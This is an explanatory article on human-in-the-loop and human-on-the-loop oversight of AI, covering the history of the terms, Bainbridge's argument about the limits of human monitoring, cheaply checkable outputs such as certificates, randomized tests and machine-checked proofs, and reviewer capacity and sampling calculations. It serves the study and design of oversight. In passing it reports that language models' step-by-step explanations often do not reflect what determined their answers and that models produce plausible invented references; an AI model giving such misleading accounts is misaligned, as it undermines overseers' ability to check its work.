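# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI, and the limits of human checking

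## The two kinds of human oversight and where the terms come from

Human oversight of AI means having people approve, watch or correct what an automated system does. It takes two main forms. In human-in-the-loop oversight, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. The "loop" is the system's repeated cycle of taking in information, picking an action and carrying it out. The person's place in relation to that cycle affects how fast the system can run and what kind of mistake gets through.

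### Does the system wait?

People use these terms loosely, but one test sorts most cases: does the system wait for the person?

- Human-in-the-loop: the system waits for a person's approval before an action takes effect.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts without waiting, while a person supervises and can intervene.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: no person can intervene while the system acts.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies human involvement by cause and effect, makes nearly the same distinction. If the output takes effect unless someone outside the process intervenes, the person who can veto or correct it is on the loop. If the output requires a person's sign-off, that person is in the loop, even if the sign-off has become routine.

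The distinction depends on whether the system needs a person's answer before it acts. A clerk who approves everything without reading it is still in the loop, because the term doesn't cover how well the person checks. Software that displays "sending in sixty seconds unless you cancel" puts the person on the loop, even though it pauses, because it goes ahead if the person does nothing.

Suppose a bank uses software to score every outgoing payment for signs of fraud. With a human in the loop, the software puts each payment in a queue, and an analyst checks the payee, the amount, the score and the customer's history before releasing or rejecting it. No payments leave the bank while the analyst is away, so legitimate payments such as rent and salaries are delayed along with fraudulent ones.

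Now the bank changes one setting and runs the same software with the analyst on the loop. Payments leave at once. The analyst has the same screen and can freeze an account or try to recall a payment, but payments, including fraudulent ones, still go out while the analyst is at lunch. The bank then has to try to get the stolen money back, which is sometimes possible. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that banks catch some fraud as it happens and some only afterwards, in time to reverse the transaction. If the bank runs the software overnight with nobody on shift and no way to halt it, humans are out of the loop until morning.

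An inattentive analyst can let a bad payment through in both set-ups. With a human in the loop, the payment goes out only if the analyst approves it, while with a human on the loop it goes out unless the analyst notices and stops it.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The idea of a person supervising a machine that mostly runs itself comes from engineering, in large part from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A fully autonomous robot would have been of some use, but nobody knew how to build one for such a demanding environment. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank suggested two ways around this. One was supervisory control, in which a person gives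 tasks to a machine and then monitors it while it runs its own control loop. The other was to automate by degrees, for which they drew up a ten-level scale.

According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Most later writers know them from a condensed list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used. The table paraphrases that list and adds a last column for the waiting test, which is not in the original.

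| Level | What the computer does | Does it wait for the person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Yes: in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | No: on the loop |
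| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No: on the loop only if the person can still intervene |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | No: same condition as level 7 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to do so | No: same condition, and harder to meet |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No: out of the loop |

The boundary between the two kinds of oversight falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the system acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

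Johnson and colleagues think the scale has done some harm, though people still rank AI products this way. Machine autonomy appears to rise steadily with each level, but a computer that narrows a thousand options to three, which is only level 3, may have most of the control if the person has no other way of learning what the options were. The original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Parasuraman and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems by separating four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A medical system might gather and analyse scans without help and still leave the decision to a doctor.

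The human role in supervisory control was also broader than the phrase "on the loop" now suggests. Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* lists six jobs for a human supervisor: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Current descriptions of on-the-loop oversight tend to mention monitoring and intervening but omit diagnosis, although a supervisor who can't tell what has gone wrong will have trouble knowing whether to intervene. Sheridan and Verplank expected better computers to take over some human functions and make the others more demanding.

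### The three-way division in weapons policy

The terms became familiar through arguments about weapons. The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) foresaw people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the division that many people still use. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without human input. Human Rights Watch wrote that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way, and did not claim to have invented the scheme.

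The Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject used different terms. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is an on-the-loop weapon. The directive's "autonomous weapon system" covers both out-of-the-loop and supervised weapons. Two people discussing "autonomous weapons" may therefore make different assumptions about whether a human is supervising them.

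Real weapons were hard to sort into these categories. The C-RAM is a rapid-firing gun that the United States first deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. *Losing Humanity* cites a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies each target, which would place the operator in the loop. It also quotes Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, who wrote that the operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it, which would barely count as being on the loop. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, on trial along the border with North Korea in 2010, could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode, so its category depended on which mode was in use.

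Human Rights Watch dealt with the half-second problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is formally on the loop but the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. The same caution makes sense outside war, because an operator who can intervene in principle but never in time provides no supervision.

### Training data and "human-in-command"

When machine-learning engineers say "human in the loop", they often mean that people label data or correct a model's answers so that the next version will be better. Someone who labels ten thousand photographs of tumours may improve a diagnostic model a great deal, but has no say over what the model tells a particular patient. A company can truthfully advertise a human in the loop in this sense even if nobody checks what its product does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi,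 2026) traces the current phrase to three sources: this training work, the authorising of weapons, and aviation, the tradition behind Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators badly prepared to step in.

The meanings now overlap in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. When a user approves or refuses an agent's next step, that choice determines whether the agent proceeds and can also serve as training data, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Some writers on agents have also changed what "human-in-the-loop" means. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the term to systems in which the AI takes most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" where a person keeps the final decision. By the waiting test, its version of human-in-the-loop is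 mixed, because some actions wait for a person but most do not, and buyers of such a system would do well to ask which ones wait.

European policy added another term, "human-in-command", in 2019. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, and the Commission's summary of them lists the term beside the two older approaches. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use the system. At the imaginary bank, that is the job of the directors who decide whether to buy the screening software, which payments it may handle, and whether an analyst may overrule it. They could do this well without ever seeing a payment, so human-in-command can be combined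 with either of the older approaches but cannot replace them.

The Commission's other definitions also differ somewhat from the waiting test. It describes human-in-the-loop as intervention in every decision cycle, which it says is often "neither possible nor desirable". Its definition of human-on-the-loop includes intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring once it runs. The guidelines were not binding, and the legal duties came later.

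### Control, oversight and where the system ends

Manheim and Homewood draw a different distinction, between "control" and "oversight". They say regulators and researchers treat the two as the same thing, and they propose separating them by timing and purpose. Control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Examples include a programmed spending limit and a requirement that a person approve each action. Oversight either reviews what has happened or works at the level of policy and management. It mostly aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Examples include audits, accident reports and appeals against automated decisions. They call the two together "supervision", which is roughly what most people mean by "human oversight".

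Some oversight aims at prevention, but on their account it needs control to work. An alarm that reports unusual payments prevents nothing unless the person who receives it can block the payments. The on-the-loop overseer therefore does both, overseeing while watching the system and exercising control when stopping it.

The distinction is less firm than it looks, as Manheim and Homewood themselves show with the example of a factory. An automated line makes products, and a human inspector at the end passes or rejects each one. A manager can describe this same factory in two ways. If the system is only the automated line, the inspector oversees it and removes its failures after they occur. If the system is everything up to the factory gate, the inspector is part of its control, and it has a human in the loop.

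Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of description to management, but they think it matters because it can affect how people run the system. The waiting test helps here if one specifies the action. Shipping waits for the inspector but manufacturing doesn't, so the inspector can keep a faulty brake disc from reaching a customer but can't keep the line from making two hundred more. Preventing wasted steel requires another safeguard.

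### Mixing the modes

When the test applies to actions, an organisation need not pick one mode for a whole deployment. The imaginary bank could release small payments to familiar payees while an analyst watches, and hold any large transfer to a new account abroad for approval. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar layering in aircraft, where automatic flight guidance may operate only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and people monitor it throughout.

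Builders of AI agents have settled on much the same approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or buying things, should always wait for approval, while reversible ones generally need not. It also recommends more scrutiny for actions that are expensive, that affect other people, or that the agent has not taken before in that setting. Practice seems less consistent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of the loops that developers write to keep coding agents working without constant prompting, and found human approval in 36 percent of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected live systems. The paper also warns that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the human check should come at the irreversible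 step itself.

Reversibility shows where a check matters most. Whether a person can actually perform it depends on three further questions.

If confirming that an output is right takes nearly as much time and effort as doing the work again, approval will be either very slow or a formality.

Human-in-the-loop oversight needs enough people to do the checking. An analyst at a bank may be able to check one payment well in two minutes, but the bank may still have far more payments than its staff can check. If it puts a person in the loop for every payment, either the queue will grow or the checks will get worse.

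A person on the loop needs the intervention time to be shorter than the time to harm. The intervention time runs from the start of a fault until someone has stopped it, and the time to harm runs from the same point until nobody can prevent or undo the damage. Requiring approval before the system acts removes much of this time pressure, but the delay can also be dangerous. According to *Losing Humanity*, Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an incoming rocket, and an operator has to decide almost immediately whether to fire or the interceptor is useless.

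Approval in the loop is workable if checking takes little effort, staff are plentiful and delay does little harm. If there are too many outputs to approve but people can recognise and stop a fault early enough, supervision on the loop may be enough. Some systems meet neither set of conditions. Fuel injection in a car engine, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but it needs no human overseer because engineers can set its limits completely in advance. Manheim and Homewood warn that no form of supervision may be sufficient for systems too open-ended to limit this way, and that declaring a human in the loop does not show that supervision is sufficient.

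## Deciding whether an output can be checked with less work than redoing it

A human check saves labour only if confirming an answer takes less time and effort than producing it. Some answers take months to find and a minute to confirm, while others can be confirmed only by doing the whole job again. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's short paper on process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that a human overseer cannot really check a computer.

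### Bainbridge's argument against real-time checking

A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought this was worse than awkward. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more dimensions into account and apply more exact criteria.
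2. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules.
3. That leaves the operator to judge, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.
4. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no good basis for that judgement either.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her complaint applies even to a perfectly alert operator, so it differs from the better-known one about attention, which belongs to vigilance research.

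The claim about speed and exactness holds for most control loops and for software like the imaginary bank's fraud-scoring system. It fits newer systems less well, because nobody has fully specified their decisions. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) contrasts a spreadsheet formula, which a person can verify by tracing its logic, with a machine-learning model, which estimates an answer from patterns in past cases. An overseer of such a model has no set of rules to check it against, and can only check whether the output is right.

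The step from "the computer is faster" to "the operator cannot check it" needs two further assumptions. One is that the check has to happen in real time. Putting a person in the loop removes that pressure, since the system waits, although the labour of checking stays the same. The other assumption is that checking a decision means going through it again. Sometimes it does. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. But the analyst at the bank does not have to recompute a fraud score from hundreds of variables. She can ring the customer and ask whether he sent the money. That takes two minutes and draws on evidence the software never had. (It also fails when a swindler has talked the customer into sending the money, because he will say yes.)

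People can sometimes judge whether a decision is acceptable even when they couldn't have made it themselves. An operator who could never calculate the valve settings can still see that a tank is too hot, provided that someone has told them how hot it should be. Bainbridge considered displays that show such target values, but objected that a computer that can generate the targets can also do the monitoring, which leaves the question of who would notice when the computer is wrong. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so results are a good basis for judgement only if people can see them before the damage is done.

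The last premise depends on why the organisation automated. Many organisations now buy AI to save time, not because they think their staff lack judgement. Relins and Birks describe police forces that hope to reclaim the hours officers spend on paperwork. Those officers are competent to judge a report, so they can check one, but checking it properly may use up the hours the software was supposed to save.

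Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the decisions back to where the disagreement starts. The nearest modern equivalent is to ask a language model to explain its answer, but this works less well than it seems to. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations often did not reflect what had determined the answer. Some arguments, though, can be judged on their own merits, however the model arrived at them.

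### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes more work than checking them. Someone who tries the primes in order will make 22 failed divisions before reaching 83, which works, but someone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Computer scientists call the pair a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim quick to check. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever supplied it or know how they found it.

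P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, concerns how common such problems are. Roughly, a method counts as quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether quick checking always implies a quick way to find the answer. Most specialists think it does not. An overseer doesn't need a proof, because in practice checking only has to take less work than the best known method of finding the answer.

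Certificates tend to work for claims that something exists, but not for claims that nothing does. Suppose routing software gives a delivery firm a route through forty addresses and claims that it is under 200 kilometres long. The dispatcher can check this by adding up the distances. If the software also claims that no shorter route exists, the route alone isn't enough to check that, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would be enough for every such problem. Similarly, a single example can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Buyers of AI systems often want to know that there are no errors or better answers, and the evidence they get doesn't establish that.

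Mathematics supplied a striking example in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be undone close to a given point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then the whole map can be undone, by another polynomial map. Work with the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions. It sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

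- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two calculations are enough to check it. The first shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and the second shows that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). Because three different points land in the same place, the map cannot be undone. A patient student can do the arithmetic on the points by hand. For the second point, the last coordinate of the result is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0.

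The mathematician Terence Tao called this check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven or less, with at most 360 coefficients in total. Its determinant could have had degree as high as 18, with up to 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them had to be zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published an independent computer check dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

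A person can check the example without understanding it. Tao spends most of his post trying to work out why the map works, and at one point he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. That is fine for an overseer who only has to decide whether the conjecture is false, but it would be more of a problem for one who had to predict what the same method will do next.

### Freivalds' test, and when a cheap check still needs a machine

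A check that takes little work can also use randomness. Scientists and engineers routinely multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a computer multiplies A by B and reports the answer C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in C, so n³ in all.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B without repeating the full multiplication. The checker picks a column r of n random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If AB = C, then A(Br) and Cr must be equal, so any difference proves that C is wrong. Each of the three multiplications by a column takes about n² multiplications of individual numbers.

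A small case shows how the test can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the computer reports 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Agree: error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Agree: error missed |
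| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Differ: error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Differ: error caught |

Half of the choices catch the error, and at least half will catch any wrong answer of any size. This is because each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one position in r. Changing that position from 0 to 1, with the rest of r fixed, changes the gap between the two results by exactly the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. One test has at most a 1/2 chance of missing a wrong answer, two independent tests have at most a 1/4 chance, and twenty have at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance.

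For n = 10,000, redoing the product takes about 10¹² multiplications. One test takes about 3 × 10⁸, and all twenty take 6 × 10⁹, which is less than a hundredth of the original work. The checker has to choose r at random after the computer has output C, because anyone who knew r in advance could produce a wrong answer that passes.

This check takes little computation by the usual standards, but a person could not do it by hand. At ten seconds per multiplication, 3 × 10⁸ multiplications would take about 95 years of nonstop work. Two of the three steps multiply only by zeros and ones, which amounts to adding, but the remaining step alone would take more than thirty years. An output can therefore be easier to check than to redo and still be impractical for a human to check. Here a second program has to do the checking, and the person's job becomes making sure that the program is sound and was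 given the right question.

### Machine-checked proofs and verified software

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle apply the same division of labour to reasoning. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

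The proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Anthropic had Claude write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and came to 13 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a thousand lines an hour, full time, would need over six years to finish. The theorem itself takes one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People still have to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what mathematicians mean by that sentence.

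That remaining human step gets harder with software. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is in order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Experts miss mistakes like this too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit 161 programming problems with formal specifications, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them, all of which the problem set's creators had accepted. That is a large share, though these were test problems for AI systems, and a team specifying a real product may well be more careful.

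The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026, when Anthropic and its partner Theorem described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale. The work started from fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input below a size limit, rather than the sample that testing can try, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

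According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that a program started at one of 239 particular test entry points will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. This is narrower than a guarantee that the 123 libraries are safe. It applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with inputs under 64 MB, and relies on a model of how Linux behaves with a fixed amount of memory. Claude also had to patch bugs in some of the code, and the proofs for the patched code do not cover older copies. Most office computers do not have RISC-V chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, which is much more widely used but harder to model.

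A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it gives the right answers. If a bank's software sends a payment to the wrong account and then exits normally, it has still met the no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which software breaks the unwritten rules of what it is for, and notes that these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

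Errors also tend to occur in the parts of a program that the proof doesn't cover. The blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a compression program whose developers had proved its compression and decompression code correct. A malicious 156-byte file, falsely labeled as containing several exabytes of data, could still crash it. The flaw was in the header-reading code, which nobody had verified.

Still, verification greatly reduces the work left to people. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip, which people must either read or take on trust. That is one line to read for every 250 that the proof checker's kernel checks. At a careful 200 lines an hour,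 one reviewer could read them all in about 130 hours, which is substantial but feasible.

### Analysis, risk scores and forecasts

Most of the work organisations want AI to do comes with no certificate that would make it easier to check than to redo. Relins and Birks argue against checking such work in their paper on policing. They distinguish narrow tools, such as a model that scores the risk of reoffending, from general-purpose AI, which summarises evidence, writes assessments and performs many other tasks on request.

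Relins and Birks argue that human oversight of a narrow tool is workable because the person and the tool do different work. The tool supplies a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds information the tool lacks and then decides, without being asked to check the tool's working. General-purpose AI, by contrast, takes over the officer's own analysis. To spot an error in that analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the system isn't needed, or work it out independently, which means "replicating the very work the system was introduced to perform". Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

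The argument is right about omissions but too strong about everything else. Suppose an AI summarizes a 300-page case file in two pages containing twenty statements, each with a page reference. Reading the file at two minutes a page takes ten hours. Looking up the twenty references at three minutes each takes one hour and shows whether each statement is true to its source. The reviewer can do this without repeating the analysis or knowing the answer beforehand. But the lookups can't show whether the summary left out a witness who saw the suspect somewhere else. Relins and Birks observe that an account can mislead without containing anything false. To rule that out, someone has to read the whole file. Reading thirty pages at random would take another hour and have a one in ten chance of including the page that mentions the witness.

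How much work a check takes also depends on who does it. The detective who interviewed the witnesses will notice at once if the summary leaves one out. The summary saves her only the typing, but checking it takes little work. A supervisor who has never opened the file is in the position that Relins and Birks describe.

Risk scores and forecasts pose a different difficulty because a single outcome can hardly show that one is wrong. If a model gives someone a 30 percent chance of reoffending, the score is consistent with whatever that person does. People can only check such scores in bulk, by seeing whether about 30 percent of those who scored 30 percent went on to reoffend. If the model is accurate, anywhere from 2 to 10 out of 20 such people might reoffend, so a small group reveals very little. Among 1,000, the count should fall between roughly 270 and 330, so a serious error would show.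 Even if the model has a good record, an officer who disagrees with its score for a particular man still has to decide what to do, which is Bainbridge's question of whose decision to accept. If she knows something specific that the model does not, such as that he has just lost his home, she has a reason to depart from the score. A general feeling that the score looks high is a much weaker reason.

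### Partial checks and what they miss

When a full check would take too much work, it is usually possible to test something simpler that a right answer must satisfy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks the available signals. It puts formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments. Human judgement is near the bottom, along with a model's opinion of its own work. The survey mentions ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

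For most written work, opening the cited source takes the least work of these checks. It catches invented references and statements the source doesn't support, but misses omissions, errors in the source and bad inferences from accurate quotations. The reviewer has to open the source even when the reference looks right, because language models are good at producing plausible references.

Reviewers can check forecasts, diagnoses and risk scores against what later happens. The result comes too late for the current case, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. If a court keeps everyone with a high risk score in custody, nobody will find out how many of them would have reoffended. A bank has the same problem with payments it blocks, unless it later checks whether some of them were fraudulent.

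Constraint checks test an output for things that cannot be true of a correct answer, such as a total that differs from the sum of its parts or a dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. A computer can run thousands of these checks on every output. In one project, Anthropic had an AI agent infer general properties that code should satisfy and test the code against them, which revealed bugs in widely used Python packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers had to do extensive manual validation before they could report the bugs. Constraint checks also miss wrong answers that satisfy every constraint, such as a dose that is under the maximum but for the wrong drug.

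Running tests on AI-written code has the same weakness. In a 2025 study cited by Relins and Birks, Rein chose programming tasks because a computer could check the results, and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. Combining partial checks helps if they miss different things. Looking up references and reading a random sample of the file together cover more than doing twice as much of either. When two checks miss the same errors, using both mostly just makes the reviewer more confident.

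### A procedure for sorting outputs by checking cost

The following steps need a few days of staff time and some real outputs from the system.

1. Write down each claim that the output has to satisfy, and treat the claims separately. "Every statement in this summary is accurate" and "this summary leaves out nothing important" have very different checking costs.
2. Have competent people produce some of the outputs from scratch, and time them.
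3. Ask what the system could supply to make each claim quicker to confirm, such as page references, intermediate results or a formal proof, and make that part of the required output. Suppliers often leave it out. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or run records that someone would need to reproduce a result.
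4. Have the people who will do the checking check some outputs, and time them too. Include some outputs that are known to be wrong, because a quick check that misses the errors isn't cheap.
5. Compare the times. Checking saves work only if the checking time, plus the share of outputs rejected multiplied by the time to redo one, is less than the time to redo one. If redoing takes 60 minutes, checking takes 15 and reviewers reject a fifth, the average is 15 + 12 = 27 minutes and the system saves more than half the work. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 and the organisation would do better without the system.
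6. Put each claim into one of the groups below.

| Checking cost | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low for a person | A route under a stated length | Have a person check each one |
| Low for a machine only | A large matrix product, a formal proof | Run the checker, and have people examine the checker and the specification |
| Low for part of the claim | A summary with page references | Check that part, and record what remains unchecked |
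| Measurable only in bulk | A risk score, a forecast | Track outcomes, and have people add what the model doesn't know |
| About the same as redoing | An open-ended assessment with no sources | Redo the ones that matter, or change the task |

Changing the task is often the best option in the last group. Relins and Birks recommend a narrow tool wherever one can do the job, and the same reasoning supports giving a general tool narrow tasks. An officer who asks an AI system "is this suspect dangerous?" gets a long answer that would take hours to verify. If she asks it to list every page of the file that mentions a weapon, she can confirm each entry in seconds, and a plain word search will find many of the pages it missed.

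## Working out how many outputs people can review

If a system decides 10,000 insurance claims a day, checking each one for only three minutes takes 500 hours a day.

### The capacity calculation

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, says reviewers can keep up only if V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Dividing C by L gives the review capacity, which is the most outputs people can properly review in the period.

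Suppose a health insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours. A reviewer on an eight-hour day may have six hours for checking after breaks, meetings and messages, so the insurer would need 84 reviewers (500 ÷ 6, rounded up).

Now suppose the insurer has five reviewers. Together they have 30 hours, enough to check 600 of the 10,000 decisions, or 6 percent. If the insurer requires them to approve all 10,000, they have 10.8 seconds for each decision, which keeps a human in the loop but leaves no time to read a claim.

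L has to be an average that includes the hard cases. If 95 percent of claims take two minutes and the other 5 percent take 22, the average is three minutes. A manager who watched a few typical reviews and planned for two minutes would hire 56 people, and they would fall behind on the first day.

Cutting L to make the calculation work changes the decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Granting a patent is the quick option for an examiner, just as agreeing with the system is for a reviewer of AI decisions.

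### Why queues grow before everyone is busy

With 84 reviewers, the insurer has 504 hours for 500 hours of work, which leaves only four hours spare. Claims arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save up the time they spend waiting for one, so the insurer needs spare capacity to clear the backlog after a burst.

For example, a single reviewer who takes an average of three minutes per claim can review 20 an hour if there is always one waiting. The load, ρ, is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. If claims arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, as in the standard queueing model, a claim waits an average of 3 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) minutes before its review starts.

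| Load | Claims per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 16 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 19.8 | 297 minutes |

When claims arrive at 19 an hour instead of 16, the wait is nearly five times as long. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still increase nearly fivefold.

Claims wait much less when a large team shares one queue, because somebody is usually about to finish. In the same model, claims would wait only about four minutes on average with 84 reviewers at 99 percent load. But the team has only four spare hours a day in total. If five reviewers call in sick, the rest leave 520 claims unreviewed, and the full team then needs six and a half days to catch up.

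Sharing a queue also requires that any reviewer can take any claim. If all the heart surgery claims go to the one cardiologist, they can be left waiting while other reviewers are free.

### What a random sample can prove

The insurer with five reviewers could estimate how often the system is wrong by having them check 600 decisions chosen at random. Suppose they check n decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So with 95 percent confidence the error rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

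If reviewers check 600 outputs in a day and find no errors, they can put the error rate below about 0.5 percent, which still allows up to 50 wrong decisions a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks with no errors, or five days' work. If the reviewers find one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of checks, and they need about 4,700 checks.

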